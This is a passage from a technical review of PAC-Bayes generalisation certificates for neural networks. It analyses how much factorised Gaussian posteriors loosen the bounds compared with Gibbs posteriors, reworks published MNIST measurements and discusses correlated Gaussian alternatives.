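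The effect is easy to estimate for the MNIST network. Ignoring biases, each unit in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming and 128 outgoing weights. Suppose the random starting weights have variance τ² and training moves them only slightly. After a rearrangement, each moved weight is compared with the starting value of a different weight, so its expected squared distance from the prior's centre grows by 2τ². The log density of the prior then falls by 912τ²/σ₀² per moved unit. If τ² is a tenth of σ₀², that is 91 nats per unit in the first layer and 14 in the second. Each moved unit multiplies the number of possible rearrangements by at most 128, which adds only 4.9 nats and cannot offset the fall. The rearranged copies together therefore hold a negligible share of G, and the 993 nats almost entirely disappear.

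The gap shrinks in this case because G loses its extra modes, without any improvement in F. Centring the prior on the random initialisation also helps F directly, since trained weights are usually closer to their starting point than to zero. In Pitas's MNIST experiments, this change of centre turned vacuous bounds into nonvacuous ones, even with the same variance for every weight.

Random centring does not remove modes that correspond to genuinely different solutions. If there are K such modes with equal mass, the Gaussian restriction still adds ln K nats to the KL divergence.

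### Equal rates of convergence

The main theoretical defence of the Gaussian restriction comes from Alquier and colleagues, who study how quickly the true risk approaches the best achievable risk as data accumulate. Their oracle bounds depend on the unknown true risk, so they cannot be computed from data, but they do give rates of convergence. Restricting the posterior to a family such as factorised Gaussians raises the oracle bound by exactly 2/(nλ) times a KL divergence. This divergence is measured from the closest member of the family to a Gibbs posterior defined with the true risk and λ/2. If this term shrinks at least as fast as the rest of the bound, the restricted posterior converges at the same rate as the Gibbs posterior.

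They verify the condition for linear classifiers with d features. They assume that a small rotation of the classifier changes its prediction on only a proportionally small share of examples. With suitable choices of prior and temperature, the Gibbs posterior and its Gaussian approximations then all have an excess risk of at most

√(d/n) ln(4ne²) + smaller terms

This holds for full-covariance Gaussians, factorised Gaussians, and even Gaussians with a single shared variance. If few examples lie near the decision boundary, the rate improves to d ln(n)/n, close to the best possible rate of d/n.

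However, the gap can still be large when the rates are equal. The leading term above is already 0.19 for ten features and 60,000 examples, and it is 1.64 for a linear classifier on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. A guarantee this loose cannot rule out a difference of several points between two posteriors.

The same paper's experiments show how far apart the posteriors can be on real data. Alquier and colleagues compared error rates on seven standard datasets, using a sequential sampling method to approximate the Gibbs posterior.

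| Dataset | Features | Factorised Gaussian | Full-covariance Gaussian | Sampled Gibbs posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 7 | 31.0% | 21.3% | 22.3% |
| Credit | 60 | 32.0% | 33.6% | 32.0% |
| DNA | 180 | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| SPECTF | 22 | 8.0% | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| Glass | 10 | 34.6% | 19.6% | 23.3% |
| Indian | 11 | 48.0% | 25.5% | 26.2% |
| Breast | 10 | 35.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

On four of the seven datasets, the factorised Gaussian made many more errors than the other two posteriors. Alquier and colleagues suggest that either the family was too small or the optimiser got stuck in a poor local optimum. The first explanation seems more likely, because the full-covariance posterior gave good results even though it is probably harder to optimise.

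Ujváry and colleagues object that the equal-rate result covers only binary linear classification and that training may not find the best Gaussian. The first objection is slightly overstated, because Alquier and colleagues also treat ranking and matrix completion. Their general theorem applies to any model that meets the condition on the KL divergence, but they do not verify this condition for neural networks.

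### How the cost grows with the data

The formula for the gap divides by n, but the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the rate Ujváry gives for her lower bound, only if KL(F‖G) stays fixed. In the example of two weights that matter only through their sum, h is proportional to n. For large h, KL(F‖G) is about ½ ln(h/2), so ten times as much data adds about 1.15 nats to it.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes this kind of growth. A model is singular when, for example, a whole curve or surface of weight settings computes the same function, as happens in neural networks. The theory concerns the free energy, which is −ln Z when the loss is the log-loss and G is the Bayesian posterior. In a regular model, with a single best setting of its d weights, the free energy is n times the lowest loss plus (d/2) ln n, up to smaller terms. The (d/2) ln n term arises because the data determine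 each weight to within about 1/√n, and the prior mass of that region is proportional to n to the power −d/2.

In a singular model, a number called the learning coefficient replaces d/2. It is smaller than d/2 whenever the best settings form a curve or surface, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. The full formula in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) also has a correction of order ln ln n.

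The best factorised Gaussian has free energy nλ r(F) + KL(F‖P), which exceeds the Bayesian free energy by KL(F‖G). *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) notes that in singular models the two free energies have different coefficients of ln n when the approximation treats blocks of parameters as independent. *Variational Approximation Error in Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2018) states that the variational coefficient is at least as large as the Bayesian one, and lists the models for which theorists have worked it out, including mixtures of Gaussians, hidden Markov models and linear neural networks. Shinichi Nakajima and Watanabe analysed linear neural networks in *Variational Bayes Solution of Linear Neural Networks and Its Generalization Performance* (2007).

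The smallest linear network shows how the coefficients can differ. It has one input x, one hidden unit and the output uvx, where u and v are its weights. If the true slope c is not zero, every point on the curve uv = c fits equally well. The data constrain only the direction across the curve, so the learning coefficient is ½. A factorised Gaussian cannot follow the curve, so it has to be narrow in both u and v, which gives a coefficient of 1. The coefficients differ by ½, so KL(F‖G) grows like ½ ln n.

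With r hidden units and a target of rank r, one can insert any invertible r × r matrix between the layers and cancel it with its inverse. This gives r² free directions, and KL(F‖G) grows like (r²/2) ln n. For r = 10 and n = 60,000, this leading term is 550 nats, or 1.8 points at λ = 1. In ReLU networks, hidden units output zero for negative inputs and leave other inputs unchanged, so the only free directions left are rescalings, one per hidden unit.

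How much the Gaussian restriction loosens the bound depends on the coordinates. If the true slope is zero, the best settings are the lines u = 0 and v = 0. A factorised Gaussian can stretch along either line, and its coefficient is ½, the same as the Bayesian one. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) proves more generally that mean-field inference recovers the right coefficient for any singular model in normal form, where the loss is a product of powers of the separate coordinates. The weights of a neural network are not generally such coordinates.

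These results hold in the limit of large n. The MNIST network has about twice as many weights as there are training images, so the leading terms are only a rough guide for a network like that.

### Whether depth removes the cost

Much of the debate about factorised Gaussians comes from Bayesian deep learning, where researchers usually judge a posterior by its predictions. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and factorised Gaussian weights. They proved that, on certain lines through the input space, the variance of the output at a point between two others is at most the sum of the variances at those two. This limits how much the network's uncertainty can rise there between two groups of data points, where one would expect it to be higher than at the points themselves.

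Independence between the output weights is an important part of the reason. For fixed first-layer weights, the output variance is a sum of convex functions of the input, so it cannot be higher between two inputs than at both of them. Correlations between output weights could add negative terms and make this possible. Foong and colleagues found such a rise in variance when they sampled the posterior of a network with 50 hidden units by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so the restriction comes from the Gaussian family, not the network.

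Foong and colleagues also proved that the limit disappears with two hidden layers. A wide enough network with factorised Gaussian weights can come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean and variance function. In practice, mean-field variational inference did not find such solutions. Between the groups of data it was often overconfident by a factor of about ten, and adding layers did not help. Even when they started training from a factorised Gaussian that already had roughly the right mean and variance, training removed the extra uncertainty. The training objective has the same form as the lambda bound's: a data-fit term plus the KL divergence from the prior. A factorised Gaussian with more faithful predictions can therefore have a worse bound.

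*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) argues that the restriction matters little in deep networks. In a network without non-linearities, the layers multiply into a single matrix, and with three or more layers of independent weights, any two entries of that matrix can be correlated. The paper extends part of this result to networks with piecewise-linear units, for inputs within a small region. It also proves that a network with two hidden layers and factorised weights can approximate any continuous predictive distribution for regression if the second hidden layer is wide enough.

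These constructions can make the KL divergence too large for a useful certificate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may need very small weight variances and could have a very poor variational objective. Reducing a weight's standard deviation to 1% of its prior value adds 4.1 nats to the KL divergence. Doing this to every weight in one 128 by 128 layer adds 67,000 nats, which would make the lambda bound vacuous at n = 60,000.

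Their most direct evidence comes from networks with about 1,000 weights, trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. At each depth, they sampled the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, fitted a full-covariance Gaussian and a factorised one to a single mode, and measured the KL divergence between the two Gaussians. The divergence was large in shallow networks and fell rapidly as they added layers.

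This is encouraging, but Farquhar and colleagues measured the divergence from the full Gaussian to the factorised one, and the gap depends on the divergence in the opposite direction. For two weights, the two directions give the same value if each uses its own best-fitting factorised Gaussian. For the ten weights that matter only through their sum, the direction they measured gives 1.7 nats, while the gap is 9.3 nats. Their measure also leaves out other modes and any non-Gaussian shape.

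They also compare posteriors on larger networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, factorised posteriors were about as accurate as ones with correlations. Accuracy enters a PAC-Bayes bound only through the empirical risk, so these comparisons don't measure the KL term. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) shows that, of two families, the one with the larger variational gap can even predict better.

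Foong and colleagues also point out that they scaled their priors differently from the other group and did not temper the posterior. Farquhar's later thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and found that a network with three hidden layers became more uncertain between groups of data, though less than under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Since the Gibbs posterior for the bounded cross-entropy is tempered too, results for untempered posteriors may not carry over to certificates. Ujváry estimated the gap in the bound itself and also found that this gap narrowed as networks became deeper.

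## How large is the gap when it is measured?

Only one group seems to have measured the gap directly. Ujváry and colleagues sampled from the Gibbs posterior of small networks, estimated the bound for that posterior, and compared it with the certificate of a factorised Gaussian fitted to the same data. Under the kl bound, they report gaps in the certified error rate of up to 5.6 percentage points by one method and 7.5 by another. Some errors inflate these estimates and others deflate them, but the published numbers are detailed enough to work out roughly how large most of these errors are.

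### The networks and the data

All the experiments use versions of MNIST. In Binary MNIST, the network only classifies digits as odd or even, using one hidden layer of 20 units and 15,742 weights. In 14×14 MNIST, the images are half the usual width and height, and the network has two hidden layers of 128 units and 43,018 weights. Full-size MNIST uses the network from the worked certificate, with 118,282 weights. Ujváry and colleagues ran each version on all 60,000 training images and again on half of them.

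The networks are small because sampling is slow and Z is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Ujváry, whose dissertation describes the same experiments at greater length, also tried small convolutional networks but found sampling unreasonably slow.

The prior is data-free, meaning none of the images influenced it, and has the same form as in the worked certificate. Certificates with such priors are loose, so a better posterior should make a visible difference. The Gaussian posterior used for comparison comes from 150 passes of stochastic gradient descent on the lambda bound, with λ at or very near 1. The Gibbs posterior, at λ = 1, uses the bounded cross-entropy because the sampler needs a loss with a gradient.

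### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape. The height of the landscape is minus the logarithm of the target density, without its normalising constant:

U(w) = n r(w) − ln P(w)

Networks that fit the data and lie close to the prior's centre are in the valleys. Each iteration has three steps.

1. Give the particle a random push, by drawing a momentum for every weight from a standard Gaussian.
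2. Follow its motion for a fixed time in many small steps, using the gradient of U at each one.
3. Add up the height and the kinetic energy (half the squared momentum) at the start and at the end. If the total has not risen, accept the new position. If it has risen by E, accept with probability exp(−E), and otherwise stay put and count the old position again.

Exact motion would conserve the total energy, so step 3 corrects only for the error from moving in finite steps. Z cancels because only differences in energy matter. The advantage over a simple random walk is that the particle can travel a long way in one iteration and still have a good chance of acceptance.

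The sampling is slow because each small step needs a gradient over the whole training set, and Ujváry and colleagues used between 50 and 750 steps per iteration. One chain of 5,000 iterations on MNIST took about five hours at the final temperature. They ran four chains from independent seeds and dropped the first 50 iterations of each, leaving 19,800 samples. They repeated this at every temperature needed for the next part of the calculation.

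### Thermodynamic integration

Averaging over the samples gives the empirical risk of the Gibbs posterior G, but the certificate also needs its KL divergence from the prior P. At λ = 1 this is −ln Z − n r(G), so the missing quantity is ln Z. Thermodynamic integration, a technique from physics, finds it by switching the data on gradually. For any t between 0 and 1, let

G_t(w) = P(w) exp(−t n r(w)) / Z_t

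At t = 0 this is the prior, and Z₀ = 1. At t = 1 it is the Gibbs posterior. The derivative of −ln Z_t with respect to t is n r(G_t), the total loss on the training set averaged over G_t. Adding up these derivatives from 0 to 1 gives

−ln Z = n ∫₀¹ r(G_t) dt

−ln Z/n is the area under the curve of average loss against t. The KL divergence divided by n is the part of that area above the curve's final height. If a small weight on the data is enough to bring the average loss down, the KL divergence is small.

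In the four-classifier example, λ was 0.5, so the curve is half the average number of errors. It falls from 11.5 at t = 0 to 5.6 at t = ½ and 5.3 at t = 1. The trapezium rule, which joins these three points with straight lines, gives an area of 7.0, while the exact value of −ln Z is 6.07. Most of the excess comes from the first interval, where the true curve drops steeply and then flattens, so it lies well below the straight line.

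Ujváry and colleagues used seven values of t for full-size MNIST: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For the smaller networks, they used twelve or thirteen values, starting at 0.01 or 0.005.

### Allowing for sampling error

Every average in this calculation comes from a finite number of samples, and successive samples are correlated. Ujváry and colleagues tried three ways of allowing for this.

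The *strict* method keeps only 1,000 to 3,000 of the 19,800 samples, spaced far enough apart to be nearly uncorrelated. It treats them as independent and applies Langford and Caruana's correction. The Gaussian needs this correction only once, for its error rate, because its KL divergence is exact, while the Gibbs posterior also needs it at every temperature.

The *asymptotic* method uses all the samples and Jeffrey Rosenthal's confidence interval, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error. This interval requires the bias and variance of the averages to shrink fast enough, and it guarantees its stated confidence only as the number of samples goes to infinity. For the Gaussian, the method uses the usual interval from the central limit theorem.

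The *fallback* method avoids thermodynamic integration. Let Q be the distribution that the samples really come from, and F the fitted Gaussian. Writing −ln Z in terms of F and substituting it into the formula for KL(Q‖P) gives

KL(Q‖P) = n r(F) + KL(F‖P) + [ KL(Q‖G) − KL(F‖G) − n r(Q) ]

The first two terms are easy to compute, and together they give an upper bound on KL(Q‖P) if the bracket is not positive, meaning that Q is not much further from the Gibbs posterior than the Gaussian is. The loss r is the bounded cross-entropy. For MNIST with all 60,000 images, the term n r(Q) gives this condition about 1,400 nats of leeway.

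### The measured certificates

The table gives certified error rates under the kl bound in per cent, and gaps in percentage points. Two entries differ between the paper and the dissertation. The table uses the dissertation's figure for the Gibbs posterior on half of 14×14 MNIST and the paper's figure for the Gaussian posterior on all of MNIST.

| Dataset | Images | Gaussian, strict | Gibbs, strict | Gap | Gaussian, asymptotic | Gibbs, asymptotic | Gap |
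|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 30,000 | 16.00 | 13.42 | 2.6 | 14.26 | 10.65 | 3.6 |
| Binary | 60,000 | 16.40 | 10.80 | 5.6 | 14.52 | 7.02 | 7.5 |
| 14×14 | 30,000 | 24.49 | 23.76 | 0.7 | 20.59 | 18.05 | 2.5 |
| 14×14 | 60,000 | 23.79 | 18.55 | 5.2 | 19.91 | 13.35 | 6.6 |
| MNIST | 30,000 | 23.02 | 22.48 | 0.5 | 20.25 | 17.40 | 2.9 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 20.70 | 17.59 | 3.1 | 19.87 | 12.69 | 7.2 |

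The Gibbs posterior does better because it makes fewer mistakes. With all the MNIST images, it misclassifies 6.5% of the training set, against 12.4% for the Gaussian, and the test errors are similar. This comes with a larger KL divergence, about 2,000 nats against 1,176 by the strict estimate. The gaps are wider under the lambda bound, where the largest by the strict estimate is 10.9 points, on 14×14 MNIST with all the images.

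The paper gives the strict Gibbs certificate for half of 14×14 MNIST as 0.1888, while the dissertation's main results table gives 0.2376. Only 0.2376 is consistent with the other columns. With a training error of 0.0954 and a KL divergence of 0.0477 per image, the kl bound is about 0.211 before any allowance for sampling error, so a strict certificate of 0.1888 is impossible. The lambda bound on the cross-entropy in the same setting is also 0.1888, so the paper's figure is probably a copying error. Using 0.2376 instead reduces the gap in that setting from 5.6 percentage points to 0.7.

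The strict Gaussian certificate for all of MNIST is 0.2070 in the paper but 0.2287 in the dissertation's main table. Both figures are probably right, but for different numbers of weight samples. Inverting Langford and Caruana's correction gives about 1,600 samples for 0.2287 and about 20,000 for 0.2070. The Gibbs figure of 0.1759 also fits about 1,600 samples, so it should be compared with 0.2287. This makes the gap between the Gaussian and Gibbs figures 5.3 percentage points, rather than the 3.1 points obtained using 0.2070.

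### More data and larger models

Doubling the data lowered the strict Gibbs certificates by between 2.6 and 5.2 points. The Gaussian certificates hardly changed, apart from the MNIST figure with extra samples. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that mean-field variational inference makes poor use of additional data, and that the gap grows with dataset size.

They also conclude that the improvement is largest for small models, and Ujváry and colleagues repeat this on a workshop poster. Ujváry reads it as support for the idea that Gaussian approximations improve with depth. The evidence is thin. With the corrected figures, the strict gaps on the full data are 5.6, 5.2 and 5.3 points, which show no trend. On half the data, the strict gap drops from 2.6 points to 0.7 and 0.5, but the asymptotic gaps are 3.6, 2.5 and 2.9. The one-layer network also had an easier task than the two-layer ones, and Ujváry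 acknowledges that testing the hypothesis properly would take further experiments.

A comparison in the dissertation suggests that network size also affects the Gaussian's own certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had fitted a Gaussian to a network with 1.2 million weights on the same MNIST task. Their Gaussian made fewer training errors than Ujváry's (9.5% against 12.4%), but its KL divergence was seven times as large, and its certificate was 31.6%.

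### Signs that the KL divergence is too high

The Gibbs estimates can be tested against the Gaussian results. At λ = 1, the Gibbs posterior minimises the sum of bounded cross-entropy and KL divergence per image, so no Gaussian can have a lower sum. The sums below follow from the published figures. The last column gives half the asymptotic lambda bound on the cross-entropy, minus the logarithmic term.

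| Dataset | Images | Gaussian | Gibbs, strict | Gibbs, asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 30,000 | 0.0371 | 0.0371 | 0.0328 |
| Binary | 60,000 | 0.0375 | 0.0317 | 0.0199 |
| 14×14 | 30,000 | 0.0629 | 0.0812 | 0.0615 |
| 14×14 | 60,000 | 0.0603 | 0.0627 | 0.0453 |
| MNIST | 30,000 | 0.0629 | 0.0752 | 0.0608 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.0619 | 0.0567 | 0.0434 |

In three settings the strict Gibbs sum is higher than the Gaussian's, which cannot be right. On half of Binary MNIST the two sums are tied. The Gibbs sum would be higher there too with the paper's value for the Gaussian's cross-entropy, 0.0256, but the dissertation's 0.0265 fits the certificates better. Ujváry and colleagues noticed a related problem, that the Gaussian often had the better certificate for the cross-entropy, and they suspect that they considerably overestimated the KL divergence.

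The strict correction seems to be the main cause. For MNIST with all 60,000 images, it raises the average cross-entropy at t = 1 from 0.0233 to 0.0365, although the standard error of that average is only a few ten-thousandths. Similar corrections at the other temperatures raise the whole curve and so increase the area under it. With the asymptotic method, the KL divergence per image is about 0.020 instead of 0.033, and the Gibbs sum is below the Gaussian's in all six settings, so the strict figures understate the gap.

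Comparing the runs on half and all of the data also tests the asymptotic estimates. If both runs used the same prior, adding 30,000 images must raise −ln Z by at least the total loss on those images under the full-data Gibbs posterior, and by at most their total loss under the half-data one. (This is the minimisation identity for the Gibbs posterior again, with the half-data posterior as the prior.) The estimates rise by an amount within these limits on both datasets: by 780 nats for MNIST, where the limits are roughly 700 and 1,080, and by 870 nats for 14×14 MNIST, where they are roughly 740 and 1,080.

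Binary MNIST fails because the rise is only 210 nats, while the limits are about 370 and 500. Either the half-data estimate is too high or the full-data estimate is too low. If the full-data estimate is too low, the asymptotic Gibbs certificate should be at least 7.5% instead of 7.0%, and the largest gap in the study is really smaller by at least half a percentage point.

### Signs that it is too low

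Ujváry and colleagues intended the trapezium rule as a safeguard against underestimating −ln Z. If the curve of average loss is convex, straight lines between points on it lie above the curve, so the rule can only overestimate. Their proof that the curve is always convex contains an error. The second derivative of the curve is the third central moment of the total loss under G_t, which is positive when the distribution of losses has its longer tail on the high side. To show that this moment is never negative, they multiply an inequality by the average of a negative quantity without reversing the inequality.

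The claim is false in general. Suppose 99% of the prior's mass is on networks with a total loss of 10, and 1% is on networks with a loss of 0. The average loss is 9.9 at t = 0 and 6.4 at t = 0.4. The trapezium rule gives an area of 3.27 between these points, but the true area is 3.57. While most of the mass is still on bad networks, the average loss falls slowly at first and then faster, so its curve lies above the straight line used by the trapezium rule.

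It is unclear whether this happens for the MNIST networks. If the loss is quadratic and the prior is Gaussian, the third central moment is positive and the rule overestimates. A quadratic loss is a reasonable description near trained weights, but less so at small t, where the samples are close to untrained networks. Taking the value at the left end of each interval would be safer, since the curve never rises and this rule therefore always overestimates, but it is looser.

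A second problem is that the dissertation's formula starts its sum at the first temperature in the list, 0.01 or 0.005, rather than at t = 0. The diagnostics also show no samples at t = 0. If the code follows the formula, it leaves out the part of the curve where the loss is highest. Including that part would be easy, since sampling at t = 0 only requires sampling from the prior.

The bounded cross-entropy cannot exceed 1, so for the ten-digit networks the omission lowers the KL divergence per image by at most 0.01. If the average loss over that stretch is about 0.25, the loss of a network that gives all ten digits equal probability, the omission lowers it by 0.0025. On all of MNIST, correcting for 0.0025 would raise the asymptotic Gibbs certificate from 12.7% to 13.1%, and correcting for the maximum of 0.01 would raise it to 14.4%. The omission therefore makes the measured gap too large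 by roughly half a point to two points. It matters more on half the data, where even 0.0025 would cancel the Gibbs posterior's advantage in the sums for MNIST and 14×14 MNIST.

### Correlated samples and missed regions

The strict method treats the thinned samples as independent, but thinning only makes them roughly uncorrelated, so the correction could be too small and the gap overstated. This hardly matters in practice, because the correction of 0.013 in the average cross-entropy on MNIST is dozens of times the standard error, which already accounts for correlation along the chain.

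It is harder to tell whether the chains reached all the important parts of the Gibbs posterior. The usual check is R̂, a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain and is close to 1 when the chains look alike. For the average loss, R̂ was very close to 1 throughout.

The forum post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* explains why that is not enough. It criticises a 2021 study by Izmailov and colleagues, whose sampling code Ujváry reused. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so chains can produce similar predictions while spending the wrong proportions of time in different regions of weight space. In the 2021 study, R̂ was very large for some individual weights, and the post suggests that the chains spent too much time in regions with little volume.

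This objection has less force against Ujváry's much smaller networks. The dissertation also reports R̂ for individual weights. In its histograms, R̂ reaches about 1.08 on the full Binary MNIST data, the setting that also fails the test on −ln Z, and at most about 1.02 elsewhere. But R̂ cannot detect a region that none of the four chains visited. Some acceptance rates on MNIST were also below 40%, against a target of 65%, because smaller steps would have taken too long.

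The effect on the gap depends on what the chains missed. Missing equivalent regions, such as those produced by swapping hidden units, does not distort the estimate of −ln Z, because a chain that stays in one of them has the same average loss as a chain that visits them all. If the chains got stuck among unusually poor networks, the estimated loss is too high and the gap is understated, whereas the gap is overstated if they spent too long in small regions with unusually low training loss. The diagnostics do not show which, if either, happened.

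### A better Gaussian from half the data

The tightness gap is defined using the best factorised Gaussian. Ujváry concedes that training may not have found it, and the published figures show that it did not.

A certificate for the Gaussian fitted to 30,000 MNIST images can be computed on all 60,000, because the prior is data-free and the kl bound holds for every posterior. The KL divergence stays at 597 nats while the number of images doubles, so it falls to 0.00995 nats per image. The Gaussian's training and test errors are both 12.6%, so its error on the added images should be close to that. The kl bound then gives 17.8%, before any allowance for sampling error, compared with an asymptotic certificate of 19.9% for the Gaussian fitted to all 60,000 images.

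Training on twice as much data therefore gave a worse certificate than keeping the old Gaussian would have. The training objective, the sum of cross-entropy and KL divergence per image, would also be lower for the old Gaussian, at about 0.053 against 0.062 for the new one. The same calculation gives certificates of 12.9% instead of 14.5% on Binary MNIST, and 17.9% instead of 19.9% on 14×14 MNIST.

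At least 1.6 to 2.1 points of the full-data gaps come from poor optimisation, not from the Gaussian family. This weakens the conclusion that factorised Gaussians cannot make use of more data. The half-data Gaussians may be badly optimised too, which would make the true gap even smaller. Pitas found that fitting a separate variance for each weight by variational inference gave no improvement over a single shared variance. Separate variances may help little, or the optimiser may fail to find good ones.

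With these better Gaussians, the asymptotic gap on all of MNIST falls from 7.2 points to 5.1. Allowing for the missing stretch near t = 0 lowers it further, to between 3.5 and 4.7 points. Similar adjustments leave a gap of roughly 3 to 5 points for the other two networks on the full data. These ranges do not account for errors from the trapezium rule or from regions that the chains missed.

### Why the Gibbs figures are not certificates

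Ujváry and colleagues argue that even the conservative figures from the fallback method, which needs the weakest assumptions, show how inaccurate the Gaussian is. Their comparison is uneven because the published fallback figures match the kl bound with an allowance of only about 0.0003 for sampling error in the error rate, while the Gaussian certificates beside them include the full strict correction. It would be fairer to compare the fallback figures with the Gaussian's asymptotic certificates.

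| Dataset | Images | Gaussian, asymptotic | Gibbs, fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 30,000 | 14.26% | 14.17% |
| Binary | 60,000 | 14.52% | 11.84% |
| 14×14 | 30,000 | 20.59% | 23.24% |
| 14×14 | 60,000 | 19.91% | 19.20% |
| MNIST | 30,000 | 20.25% | 22.47% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 19.87% | 18.80% |

On this basis the Gibbs posterior is clearly ahead only on Binary MNIST with all the data. Using the better Gaussian for all of MNIST, both in the fallback formula and as the comparison, gives 17.7% against 17.8%. The fallback bound is deliberately loose, so this result is not evidence that the true gap is zero, but it means that the evidence for a gap of several points on MNIST depends on the thermodynamic integration.

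Even the fallback figure depends on an assumption about KL(Q‖G), which nobody can compute from the samples. The other two methods drop this term, so their results may be too low to bound the true risk. Ujváry and colleagues acknowledge that their figures rest on assumptions that no one can fully verify for such chains.

The Gibbs posterior is also harder to use in practice, because the randomised classifier needs new weights for every prediction. Drawing them from a Gaussian takes a fraction of a second, but each independent draw from the Gibbs posterior would need many more iterations of the chain. Storing the 19,800 sampled networks and picking one at random would make the certificate vacuous, because a distribution on a finite list of points has an infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior.

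Later work has met the same difficulty. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, use the same integral to bound the error of networks trained by Langevin Monte Carlo methods, which add random noise to gradient descent. They learned of Ujváry's work only after submitting their own. They prove that their bounds change little if the sampler's distribution is close enough to the Gibbs posterior in KL divergence, but they say the known convergence guarantees are too weak to make the calculation both practical and rigorous on real problems.

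Their remedy is a heuristic calibration. They train the same network on random labels, where the true error in a two-class problem must be one half, and use the result to adjust the estimate for the true labels. The adjusted bounds are close to the test error on MNIST and on two collections of colour images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. However, Maurer and colleagues aimed to predict test error from training data, not to measure how much is lost by using a factorised Gaussian. As of late 2026, no one seems to have replicated that measurement or extended it to larger networks.

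## Can a richer posterior yield a valid certificate?

A distribution can replace the factorised Gaussian in a certificate if we can draw independent networks from it, to measure the training error, and if we know its KL divergence from the prior, exactly or as an upper bound. Ujváry and colleagues drew samples by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, for which we know neither the KL divergence nor an upper bound on it. Gaussians with correlated weights meet both conditions. On MNIST they have lowered certificates by up to about seven percentage points, apart from one larger reduction relative to a baseline that looks poorly trained. Other researchers have tried to bound the error of sampled networks without computing the KL divergence.

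### The KL divergence of a correlated Gaussian

Take a prior with mean m₀ and the same variance σ₀² for each of d weights. If the posterior is a Gaussian with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, then

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ tr(Σ)/σ₀² + |m − m₀|²/σ₀² − d + d ln σ₀² − ln det Σ ]

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. Correlations affect only the determinant, det Σ. For given variances they make it smaller, which raises the KL divergence. They pay off only when they let the variances grow without raising the training error. If two weights matter only through their sum, for example, noise that raises one and lowers the other does no harm.

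The formula is exact for any covariance matrix, but the full matrix for the 118,282-weight MNIST network has about 7 billion distinct entries. Researchers therefore use restricted matrices that have fewer parameters and a determinant that is easy to compute.

The KL divergence of a mixture of K Gaussians has no closed form, but it is at most the average of the components' divergences, so using that average still gives a valid certificate. The true divergence is lower than the average by at most ln K, which is 2.3 nats for ten components.

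### Separate variances and correlations within a neuron

Pitas tried to separate the effects of the prior, the variances and the correlations. The networks had two hidden layers, each with 300 units for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10, and were trained on 50,000 images. The experiments used each dataset with its original ten classes, and with those classes merged into five and into two. Every method used the trained weights as the posterior mean, so the methods differed only in the prior and in the noise they added.

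A method can yield many certificates, because one can usually accept a higher training error in return for a lower KL divergence. Comparing a single certificate from each method might only show that one method's settings happened to be better chosen. Pitas therefore compared methods on a "risk-complexity plot". The horizontal axis shows the randomised classifier's training error, and the vertical axis shows how much the bound adds to it. Each choice of prior variance and of weight on the KL term gives one point, and the best points form a curve. A point's bound is the sum of its two coordinates, and it is vacuous if that sum is one or more. If one method's curve lies closer to the origin throughout, that method is better at every trade-off.

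On these plots, fitting a separate variance for each weight by variational inference gave almost the same curve as using one shared variance. To test whether the optimiser was the cause, Pitas assumed a quadratic loss and calculated the best variances directly from the second derivatives of that loss. On MNIST, these variances improved the bounds by 5 to 10% over variational inference. Both posteriors are factorised Gaussians with the same mean, so variational inference had evidently not found the best variances.

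Pitas then optimised the prior's variances together with the posterior's, which tightened the bounds by another 5 to 10%. These bounds are invalid because the prior depends on the training images, but they indicate how well a factorised Gaussian might do with ideal prior variances. They were still far from tight, and on CIFAR-10 all the factorised bounds were vacuous.

The last experiment, on MNIST only, allowed correlations among the weights entering the same neuron. A neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so if two inputs tend to be active together, a rise in one weight can offset a fall in the other. Pitas estimated this effect from the average products of pairs of inputs. All the neurons in a layer share one matrix, so sampling takes little computation.

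With a valid prior, this posterior gave a tighter bound than even the invalid factorised bounds. At low to medium training errors, the improvement was 8.2% with ten classes, 7.5% with five and 4.4% with two. Pitas gives these gains as plain percentages, so they could be relative changes or percentage points. The improvement over a valid factorised bound should be larger.

However, the plotted values leave out the allowance for a finite number of weight samples, so they are not complete certificates. In the bound Pitas states, this allowance is √(ln(2/δ′)/m), which is about 0.07 for 1,000 samples and δ′ = 0.01, about as large as the gains from correlations. The allowance is the same for both posteriors if they use the same number of samples, but a user would need many more samples to benefit from the improvement.

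### Rotating the Gaussian

*Dissecting Hessian* (Wu, Wu et al., 2020) includes correlations between weights while keeping the simple KL formula for independent weights. A Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight keeps the same form when the axes are rotated, so the rotation can be chosen using the data. The posterior is then a Gaussian with independent noise along the new axes, and its KL divergence from the prior is the sum of the divergences along each axis. The certificate remains valid because the rotation is part of the posterior.

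The best axes are the eigenvectors of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, along which the loss curves independently. If the loss were quadratic, a Gaussian with independent noise along these axes could match the Gibbs posterior exactly, and the tightness gap would be zero.

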